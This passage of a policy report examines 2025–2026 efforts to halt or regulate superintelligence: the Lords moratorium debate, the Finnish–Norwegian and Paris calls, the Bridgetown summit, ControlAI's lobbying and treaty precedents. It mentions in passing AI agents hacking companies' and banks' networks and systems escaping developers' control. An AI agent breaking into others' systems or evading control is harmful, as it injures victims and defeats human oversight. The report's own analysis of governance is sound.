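Hunt wanted Britain to lead, and cited the committee on human embryo research that the government set up in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. It proposed a 14-day limit on embryo experiments at a time when, by Hunt's account, scientists could keep an embryo alive for only two days. Other countries later adopted the limit. The precedent shows that a government can regulate something before it is possible, and that one country's rule can spread without a treaty. But a compute cap low enough to satisfy MIRI would stop work that companies are already doing,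 whereas the 14-day rule stopped no existing work when Warnock proposed it.

Several peers who took the danger seriously still opposed a moratorium or thought it hopeless. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called one "highly desirable" but thought it impossible in the short term with Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, thought nobody could enforce one. He wanted the government to consult on regulating general-purpose AI, and to consider a law requiring companies to let the AI Security Institute test their models, which is currently voluntary.

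Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence while the West held back. He argued that it needs far fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and is much easier to hide. His claim is doubtful with today's methods, because training a leading model takes a very large data centre, but it could become true if algorithms improve enough. Markham was also arguing against a one-sided moratorium, whereas Hunt had asked about an international one.

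Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior technology minister, replied for the government without saying whether it would propose a moratorium. She said existing regulators should supervise most AI systems at the point of use, so that, for example, the financial regulator deals with AI in banking. She praised the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models and was running a £15 million fund for alignment research. She ended by arguing that Britain's safety depends on "our being competitive in an AI-enabled world".

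Regulating AI at the point of use is a reasonable way to deal with a faulty medical chatbot, but it does little about a system that might escape control while its developer is still testing it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had similarly objected earlier in the debate that regulators could not control how people used a system more intelligent than the regulators.

Lloyd had given similar answers to oral questions in the Lords on 26 January, three days before the debate. She said people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, asked if Britain was making full use of its power to bring countries together on AI safety. Lloyd pointed to Britain's discussions of AI with other countries and to an international network of government testers that the AI Security Institute coordinates. The network, which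 includes the United States, studies how to measure what models can do and has no role in deciding whether anyone should build them.

She also mentioned the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which Britain helped to shape. This treaty shows that governments can agree on binding rules for AI, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not restrict the size of training runs.

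### Burnham's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister by September 2026, told business leaders at the UN that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards". He said AI would be the main focus of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), he repeated the plan on 9 November and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute. His government also stressed AI's potential for treating cancer and dementia.

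Common standards would set out how developers should test a model and what they should report. They could support a halt only if governments also agreed on a test result that would stop development, and Burnham has not suggested one. His government has declined to back Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence.

Three days later a British minister agreed to work more closely with Norway on testing and on aligning the two countries' approaches to AI governance. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* also covers joint work on computing infrastructure and military AI. Norway had been one of the two countries behind that autumn's best-known call for control of AI, so even a government that leads on AI safety may want more AI at home.

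### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the full text ("frontier" models are the most advanced ones). The first list of signatories has 22 names from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill.

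The leaders say that AI must stay under human "direction, oversight and control", and then make three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before they deploy a model, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
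- UN member states should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The leaders address their request for "mandatory" tests to companies and do not promise to pass laws requiring the tests. The thresholds in the last request concern what AI can do, not how much compute went into it, and the text does not specify any. If AI crossed one, the institution would convene a meeting. The states could then decide to act, but they would not have agreed in advance on what to do.

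Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports. IAEA inspectors check whether states are keeping specific promises, such as not diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency would have no comparable promises to check until governments made some. States could still create the agency first and give it stricter rules to enforce later, as they did with the IAEA, which began work in 1957, eleven years before the NPT opened for signature.

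Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders' call is not binding and does not itself create an agency. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the first list of supporters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative.

Others thought it too slow. Matthias Spielkamp of the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, during which the companies could carry on. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the European Union and the United States could act immediately by enforcing their existing laws, including those against hacking. He thinks the prospect of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour. His point is strong where an AI agent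 has already broken into someone's network, because prosecutors then have an ordinary crime to investigate, but weaker for superintelligence, since punishment after a catastrophe would come too late.

### The Future of Life Institute's verdict

Three days after the launch, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, set out the practical solutions that he found missing from the calls at the UN. He wanted every country to do four things at once:

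- license AI companies, which would have to guarantee that a system was safe and controllable before they developed it and again before they released it
- make the companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives if the harm was serious
- halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors
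- exclude companies that could not meet basic safety requirements from the country's market.

The Finnish and Norwegian call contains none of these measures. Its independent tests could supply evidence for a licence, but the leaders did not say a company must stop if its model failed them.

Aguirre did not mention a treaty in his four demands, although his institute's 2025 statement had called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Each country could adopt the demands alone, which would avoid the long negotiation that worried Spielkamp. But for most countries, exclusion from the market is the only demand that would have much effect. Kenya, for example, could not easily require a license for a training run in Texas, though it could stop a company from selling its models in Nairobi.

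### The Paris Call

French president Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November, some of them by video. The meeting followed up on the G7 summit he had hosted in June. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that leaders at the summit agreed to coordinate more closely on advanced AI and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to powerful American models.

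The November meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists six governments among the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, as did four civil society organisations. Two weeks later Macron gave the total as 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

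Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks but were not among the first six signatories, according to dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, emphasised that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

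ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. The signatories promise to create a common framework for testing advanced models, drawing on the network that Britain coordinates. The tests would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, and how people could lose control of it. Non-sensitive results would go into a public repository.

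Developers would disclose their models' known risks, help qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments would clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and set up confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both would improve warnings about serious incidents and consider a new mechanism for international cooperation.

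These promises are more detailed than the Finnish and Norwegian requests, and some of the companies concerned have made them directly. They resemble the audits in the conditional AI safety treaty, but they don't include that treaty's duty to stop a dangerous project. Published accounts of the Paris Call describe a shutdown mechanism but no official with the power to order its use.

Libnanews found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French government's announcement. In a video message to a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets. This form of enforcement resembles Aguirre's fourth demand. It could matter a great deal if the whole European Union adopted it, because few AI companies would want to lose all their European customers. But dpa-AFX noted that no official EU representative was on the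 list of participants in Paris, and France alone would have much less influence.

In an interview quoted in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), Macron said that any use of AI that endangers children should be banned. For frontier AI in general, he wanted a framework that takes account of the dangers without rejecting innovation.

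### The Bridgetown call and the UN framework

The UN and the government of Barbados held a summit in Bridgetown that brought together ministers, AI companies and safety institutes. UN officials expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The officials did not plan to negotiate a text and left military uses of AI off the agenda.

Guterres called on UN member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Countries would also get help to put these into practice. Three days earlier, Gill had said "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation" and described it as something countries could use to build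 their own safety systems.

This help may be the most useful part for many governments. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A country with no such team would struggle with an attack by an AI agent, whether or not the United States and China had agreed to a halt.

Guterres also told reporters that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, this would require developers to slow down or stop whenever safety research fell behind, and many researchers think it already has. His framework does not include such a rule, and he said the aim was not to stop innovation. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to pursue even the discussions he called for.

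Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made a more specific demand. When asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off its access to a company's models in an emergency, she agreed and said it should be a condition of the sale. She also thought an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. A kill switch would protect Barbados from a faulty system that its own hospitals or ministries were using, but it would not stop an agent attacking from servers abroad or prevent anyone from building a more dangerous one.

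### Comparing the three texts

| | Finnish and Norwegian call | Paris Call | Bridgetown call and proposed framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | no | none in published accounts | none in published accounts |
| Compute limit | no; it mentions capability thresholds but sets none | none in published accounts | none in published accounts |
| Binding duty | no | detailed promises, with no announced sanctions | no |
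| Verifying body | UN members should explore an institution that could enable verification | independent evaluators, but no new inspectorate | independent oversight, but no named inspectorate |
| Next step | governments discuss an institution | signatories create a common testing framework | UN members begin talks |

All three texts would allow the earlier example run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and even a run using a hundred times as much compute. A company that had signed the Paris Call would be expected to let outsiders evaluate the finished model, publish its known risks and have a way to switch it off. Google and Meta had not made these commitments under the Paris Call when it was launched, and no penalty was announced for signatories that break them.

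## ControlAI's campaign among lawmakers and what advocates count as progress

No government has offered to sponsor a ban on superintelligence, so ControlAI is trying to build demand for one by talking to lawmakers individually. Under its Direct Institutional Plan, its staff write policies against superintelligence, explain the danger to everyone involved in the democratic process, and ask each to take a public position. The group started in Britain in late 2024 and later expanded to Canada, the United States and Germany.

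### From a cold email to a bill

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's British work, first approached parliamentarians who already had an interest in AI. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that this was slow, and that writing to people with no known interest worked better than she expected. She kept following up when they didn't answer, and she says nobody got angry and some thanked her.

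A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. Of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025, 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. She therefore introduces the claim that AI could cause extinction by showing parliamentarians the 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. She lets them read the list of signatories, which includes Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies, so that she doesn't have to defend the claim on her own authority. Then she explains how developers train AI systems and why they can't fully predict the results.

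Some parliamentarians suspect that AI companies are exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. When another parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop anything too dangerous, García Martínez asked whether boards always manage to prevent harm.

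ControlAI ends its meetings with lawmakers by asking them to sign its statement. When the group first showed the wording to MPs and their staff, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and by May 2025 one in three of the lawmakers it had met had signed.

ControlAI then asks lawmakers to act, for example through a public statement, a parliamentary question, a debate or an amendment. García Martínez began raising these options earlier in her meetings after a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" ControlAI also presented a draft bill to the prime minister's office and invited MPs to introduce it. In September 2026, Sobel introduced the group's bill to ban superintelligence.

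### How many lawmakers

ControlAI supplied all of these totals.

| Date | British signatories | People briefed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | one in three of those briefed | more than 70 British parliamentarians |
| December 2025 | more than 100 | not given |
| January 2026 | more than 110 | more than 200 parliamentarians across several countries |
| March 2026 | not given | 279 lawmakers, and more than 90 US congressional offices |
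| 5 May 2026 | 125 | more than 160 meetings in Britain |
| August 2026 | more than 125 | more than 400 lawmakers in four countries |

Of the 125, 93 were MPs or peers at Westminster and 32 were members of the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The page for ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* listed about 120 names in May 2026 (one MP appeared twice), so outsiders can check most of these endorsements. They can't check the number of briefings this way, because MPs do not have to disclose their meetings.

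The American figure may overstate contact with lawmakers, because a briefing at a congressional office can involve only staff. By May 2026, ControlAI had met just 18 members of Congress.

A count of past signatures can also overstate current support. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May, two days after the count of 125. Before the vote, 25 of the listed signatories sat in those two parliaments, and some of them may no longer hold office.

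*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) describes three stages in the growth of signatories. The first ten signatories were the hardest to win. The next 30 or 40 came steadily, one briefing after another. After that, signatories introduced their colleagues, more constituents wrote in, and the message spread "faster and faster".

The later totals don't show that acceleration. ControlAI took about a year to pass 100 British signatories, which it did in the week of 11 December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. It added roughly 25 over the next five months, and its home page still listed more than 125 in August. The rounding could hide a few new names, and ControlAI was putting more effort into other countries, but support at Westminster seems to have grown more slowly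 in 2026 than in 2025.

### What the signatories agreed to

The first of the British statement's three short paragraphs reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company leaders have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. ControlAI describes the statement's signatories as recognising this risk, but a lawmaker could sign because they think the warning deserves attention, without thinking that extinction is likely.

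The statement's second paragraph says that specialised AI brings benefits, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The last paragraph asks the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise before winning the 2024 election, so its MPs were asking their own government to keep a party promise. The statement does not propose a ban, treaty or compute limit.

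ControlAI asked lawmakers for much more when it launched its Canadian campaign in June 2026. It asked them to support a statement that Canada should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The statement doesn't specify how the regime would check compliance or when the ban could end. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* reports that more than 30 MPs and senators supported it, including Liberals, Conservatives and independents.

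The tracker names only 16 of them. One, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the MPs in his party, the Bloc Québécois, so his signature probably accounts for about half of the Canadian total. A whole party's support is useful because its MPs can vote together, but it doesn't show that ControlAI persuaded each of them.

In Germany, the campaign had barely begun by April 2026. A German version of the statement, apparently a draft, listed one supporter and still said that "Canada should negotiate" the ban.

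The Canadian signatories can therefore count as supporters of an international ban, but the 125 British signatures don't by themselves show support for one, because a British signatory might want only compulsory safety tests. This difference is easy to miss on ControlAI's home page, which reports the British signatories' support beneath a call to prohibit superintelligence.

Some British signatories support an international ban or moratorium. The Bishop of Hereford urged ministers to back a moratorium in January, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Hereford speaks in debate on establishing moratorium on super-intelligent AI* (2026). García Martínez says her conversations with lawmakers moved from regulation towards prohibition as they learned more, and that MPs called for a prohibition in debates and newspaper articles in December 2025. Counting the supporters of a treaty would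 require checking each signatory's own statements.

Other signatories have different priorities. In an interview with Ahmed (2026) for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Baroness Berger, a prominent supporter, defined success as heavy investment in Britain's own AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails". She also wants global regulation, so she might well support a treaty. But a cap of 10^24 FLOP would prevent British companies from using the new investment to train a model as large as those foreign companies already have.

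### What advocates count as progress

Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), published highlights from ControlAI's impact report for 2025. He argues that countries will not spend money or diplomatic influence on stopping superintelligence until their leaders understand the danger. ControlAI therefore wants to spread awareness first and then build a coalition of countries that take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war. Those countries would ban it at home and negotiate an international agreement, which they could enforce with inspections and sanctions.

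The campaign has produced several kinds of result along the way, and they are evidence of different things.

| Result | Type of progress | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| more than 400 lawmakers briefed | activity | ControlAI's own count |
| more than 160,000 messages from constituents in Britain and the United States | activity | ControlAI's own count |
| 18 media publications and 14 videos | activity | ControlAI's count of published work |
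| 125 British and more than 30 Canadian signatories | endorsement | published names, though the lists are incomplete |
| debates and hearings | attention in parliament | official records |
| an amendment and a bill | proposed legislation | official records |
| a government proposal for an international ban | policy change | none so far |

The 160,000 messages came from about 30,000 people, or roughly five each. The creators who worked with ControlAI have more than 20 million subscribers in total, but the impact report doesn't give the number of people who watched the videos.

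MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also hold that understanding must come before agreement. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the people able to start an international conversation must first "understand this problem", according to openparliament.ca. FLI's 2025 statement aimed to build common knowledge. But judged by Aguirre's four demands to governments, a speech about the risk would count as little progress unless rules followed.

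### Does one step lead to the next?

The connection between briefings and signatures is the best supported. According to ControlAI, about 48.5% of the British politicians it met signed afterwards, excluding existing supporters. Those who agreed to a 45-minute briefing were probably more open to the message than those who never replied, so the rate might not hold for the rest of Parliament.

Briefings also can't account for all 125 signatures. Even if each of 160 meetings had been with a new politician, a rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatories. More than 40 must have signed in another way, for example by email or before their meeting began. This fits García Martínez's account of support spreading between colleagues. The constituents' emails seem to have mattered less, directly producing an estimated five to ten British signatures.

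ControlAI also has reasonable evidence that its work contributed to the debates in the House of Lords. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that Lord Hunt, who secured the January debate on a moratorium, thanked the group for its support, as did Foster. Both had signed the statement. But a peer can ask for such a debate without a large coalition, so a few active supporters may have mattered more than the total number of signatures. It is also unclear whether Hunt would have raised the subject without ControlAI.

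In Canada, committees of both houses heard the campaign's case. Connor Leahy, the group's US director, gave evidence to a Senate of Canada committee in April 2026. He also asked a Commons committee for an international agreement restricting the precursors of superintelligence, and for Canada to prevent anyone from building it on Canadian soil, according to the House of Commons of Canada. Miotti, Bourgon, Tegmark and Aguirre testified too. The invitations show that the committees were interested, but several of the witnesses had been campaigning for a ban for years, so their testimony isn't evidence that Canadian lawmakers had come to support one.

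Debate has not yet changed government policy. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, described the British minister's reply to Hunt as a way to dismiss the proposal.

ControlAI's first legislative result was a proposed amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Sobel and a cross-party group of MPs put it forward on 18 March 2026 with ControlAI's help, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency and require a report that considered superintelligence as a possible cause. This is less than a ban, because a company could still train a superintelligence unless its work caused, or seemed likely to cause, an emergency.

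The American debate in September 2026 shows that an outside event can draw more attention than years of briefings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned that the leading companies were racing ahead irresponsibly. Lawmakers who rarely discussed AI regulation responded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Recent cases of AI agents hacking other companies' systems had already increased concern. ControlAI's briefings may have made some offices more willing to listen, but nobody has measured this.

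The lawmakers also disagreed on a response. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) lists proposals for a new regulator, kill switches, compulsory testing and talks with China, while Sanders and his allies wanted a ban. People can accept ControlAI's warning but reject its solution. According to the article, there was little sign that Congress would pass any of these proposals.

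### How does the campaign compare with others?

In a 2026 study on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author tried to judge whether 125 signatures was an impressive result by comparing the campaign with eight others in Britain. Both are members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. They chose well-known, relatively successful campaigns of varying size and method, and recorded how many supporters each recruited, how long it took and how many staff worked on it.

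Two of the campaigns are hard to compare with ControlAI's because the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors (1,152 in about two months) and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. The others sought support in Parliament.

| Campaign | Lawmakers | Time | Lawmakers per year | Staff working on Parliament | Lawmakers per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
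| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | about 1 year | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | about 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net-zero policies | about 50 | about 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | more than 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
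| Results UK, on international development | more than 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |

The last column is calculated from the study's totals and staffing estimates. lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI was among the fastest campaigns and that its briefings produced more endorsements per staff member than the other methods did. The conclusion about speed is better supported. Zero Hour would have had more endorsements per staff member than ControlAI if one person worked on Parliament, but fewer if two did. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group's range also overlaps with ControlAI's figure.

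The rate also depends on the start date. The study counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says her team began asking for signatures in September. From that date, ControlAI recruited about 75 lawmakers a year, fewer than the People's Pledge did. The People's Pledge figure includes only MPs, whereas ControlAI also approached peers and devolved members, who together outnumber MPs. ControlAI recruited about 46 MPs over the study's 16 months, or about 35 a year, the same rate as Zero Hour, which recruited 192 over five and a half years.

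Averages over different periods can also mislead. A campaign may recruit its most sympathetic supporters early and then slow down, so a 15-year average may understate how quickly the Conservative Environment Network recruited at the start. Comparing the first 16 months of every campaign would be fairer.

lgonza and the co-author rate ControlAI's request as demanding and its issue as very new. Publicly raising the possibility of extinction does carry a risk for a politician. But the policy requested was one the government had already promised, and many members of the public probably already favoured something similar. In a YouGov poll conducted with ControlAI, 87% of respondents in Britain wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

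The study also says ControlAI started without structural advantages such as insider founders, celebrity supporters or established public concern. Its staff did lack contacts in Parliament, which makes the result more impressive. But they could open every briefing with a warning signed by some of the most famous people in AI, and few new campaigns have anything as persuasive. García Martínez found that the list of signatories changed how lawmakers received her.

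The study discloses a clear conflict of interest. ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community, supplied much of the data and had a chance to comment on the draft. lgonza and the co-author also admit that they can't separate the quality of the method from the skill of the people using it, or know which lawmakers would have reached the same views anyway. They searched for earlier coalitions of lawmakers concerned about AI extinction risk and found none, but did not check every legislature.

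ControlAI probably recruited lawmakers unusually quickly for a small team working on an unfamiliar subject. But that evidence is not enough to support the study's recommendation to donors, which calls more funding for the campaign "among the most cost-effective" ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. The study compares signatures and staff, but includes no campaign budgets and no estimate of how much a signature reduces the risk.

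The study's own examples show that signatures are only loosely connected to laws. The Big Ask got its climate bill into the government's programme within 18 months, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. More than 100 organisations helped that campaign, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. Zero Hour won the support of almost twice as many lawmakers as ControlAI and was still campaigning for its bill more than five years later. None of the campaigns needed the United States and China to agree with Britain, so the study is weak evidence about the chance of a treaty.

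### Does awareness have to come first?

When critics complain that nothing has changed, ControlAI's advocates reasonably reply that stopping superintelligence would require governments to give up something valuable, and that governments won't do this for a danger they have barely heard of. García Martínez therefore expected progress to be slow at first, until the issue began to spread by itself.

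The Canadian campaign offers some support for this. One staff member, Samuel Buteau, led the work there, and ControlAI reports that it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. Committees held hearings, and lawmakers then signed a statement calling for an international ban. ControlAI had repeated its early British results in a second country, with a more ambitious request. The growing number of AI incidents may also have helped in both places, and García Martínez herself says the spread of deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development have made lawmakers more receptive.

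Advocates can use this argument to explain almost any delay, because whenever a government does nothing, they can say that too few people understand the risk yet. A useful test needs a deadline, and the impact report came close to setting one by calling 2026 "the year to translate this momentum into concrete policy change" in Britain. By late November, ControlAI had turned its support into proposed legislation, which was more than it had a year earlier, but not into government policy.

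Some people who share ControlAI's concern would prefer to spend the effort differently. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* was glad that ControlAI had stopped campaigning about deepfakes, but was still unsure whether calling for a moratorium works better than building support for the AI Security Institute and better model tests. Better tests might bring smaller benefits sooner. ControlAI argues for going further because such tests would leave companies free to build superintelligence.

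In Britain, ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office but has mostly met backbench MPs and peers, who can vote and apply pressure but can't set government policy. lgonza and a co-author searched official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found about 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry or its supporters, and roughly one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, the figures were 314 and zero. They caution that ministers have good reasons to meet companies and that the records leave out many informal contacts. Still, ministers decide whether Britain proposes a treaty, and in the recorded meetings they heard about AI mostly from the companies that a ban would restrict.

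## Why the proposals have signatories but no government sponsor

In November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama called for negotiations on a treaty to limit autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports, and the talks produced none. Because seven governments sponsored this treaty despite great-power opposition, such opposition alone can't explain why no government has sponsored a ban on superintelligence.

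### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed by Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, traces the talks to a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings. The next year governments took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal.

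Russia, the United States and others did so in 2021, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of about 180 organisations, called the CCW a dead end and wanted to continue elsewhere. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, records that Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, and the Philippines took the subject to regional conferences in 2023.

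When the seven governments returned to the CCW in 2026, nearly 100 states wanted binding rules soon. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of government experts now has until 2028 to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

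### A treaty that smaller states began

The sponsors of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons got further because they avoided a process that required consensus. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. In 2016 Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa proposed negotiations in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty, and it entered into force in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

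A group of small states could begin a treaty against superintelligence in the same way, but it would be much less useful without the leading powers. Supporters of the nuclear ban hoped it would gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, even for states that stayed outside. Advocates of a halt think a single superintelligence built by an outsider could kill everyone, and shame might take decades to work. Nuclear campaigners could also point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the catastrophe a halt is meant to prevent has never happened.

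In one respect smaller states have more power over AI than they had over nuclear weapons. The Dutch government could stop ASML from exporting the machines that make advanced chips. But those machines contain American parts, so the Netherlands would struggle to use this power against Washington.

| Proposal | State sponsors | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons ban | six governments in 2016 | in force, without any nuclear-armed state |
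| Limits on autonomous weapons | seven governments in 2026 | two more years of work, legal force undecided |
| Finnish and Norwegian call on AI | Finland and Norway | 32 states and the European Commission signed a non-binding text |
| Halt to superintelligence or cap on compute | none known | no talks |

A good explanation must account for the missing sponsor in the table's last row without implying that the other proposals should have lacked sponsors too.

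### The drafts and their authors

Nonprofits wrote the drafts on superintelligence, and no foreign ministry backs them. This matters less than it might seem, because state backing doesn't guarantee negotiations. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament campaigners published a model treaty for abolishing nuclear weapons, and Costa Rica had the UN circulate it to other governments the same year. Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted an updated version in 2007, but governments never negotiated on the text.

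FLI's own experience is stronger evidence. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York on an autonomous weapons treaty with the governments of Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Austria's foreign minister and Nigeria's defence minister. FLI also collected tens of thousands of signatures against superintelligence, but did not get a government to propose a ban. It evidently knows how to work with governments, so the subject probably explains the difference.

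Part of that difference may come from which ministry handles the issue. Foreign and defence ministries have long dealt with weapons treaties. When Lord Hunt asked the British government about a moratorium on superintelligence, the minister who replied worked for the business and technology departments, whose job includes helping the AI industry grow. A nonprofit might have more success approaching a country's disarmament diplomats, though nobody has tested this.

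Signing a statement also takes much less commitment than sponsoring a treaty. Fewer states supported limits on autonomous weapons when support required more of them. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. More than 70 had said in September that they were ready to start in November, and seven made the proposal. These figures overstate the drop in support, because a joint proposal needs few authors and some UN members don't belong to the CCW.

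But a government can sponsor a treaty without committing to its details. The seven governments asked for negotiations, which would have settled the details later. A government could do the same with FLI's one-sentence statement, which would require little drafting, but none has. The ban itself is more likely the obstacle. A retired admiral can endorse it on his own behalf, but a prime minister would have to defend it to companies, allies and the finance ministry.

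The campaign against superintelligence may be too young to have a government sponsor. Stop Killer Robots launched in April 2013. Pakistan called for a ban the following month, but Austria, Brazil and Chile didn't formally propose a treaty until 2018, five years after the launch. Miotti and Wasil published their draft only three years ago, so a formal proposal isn't overdue by this standard. It is harder to explain by the campaign's age why no government has even called for a ban. If no government has made a formal proposal by late 2028, the campaign's age will be a much weaker explanation for that too.

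### Two rivals and everyone else

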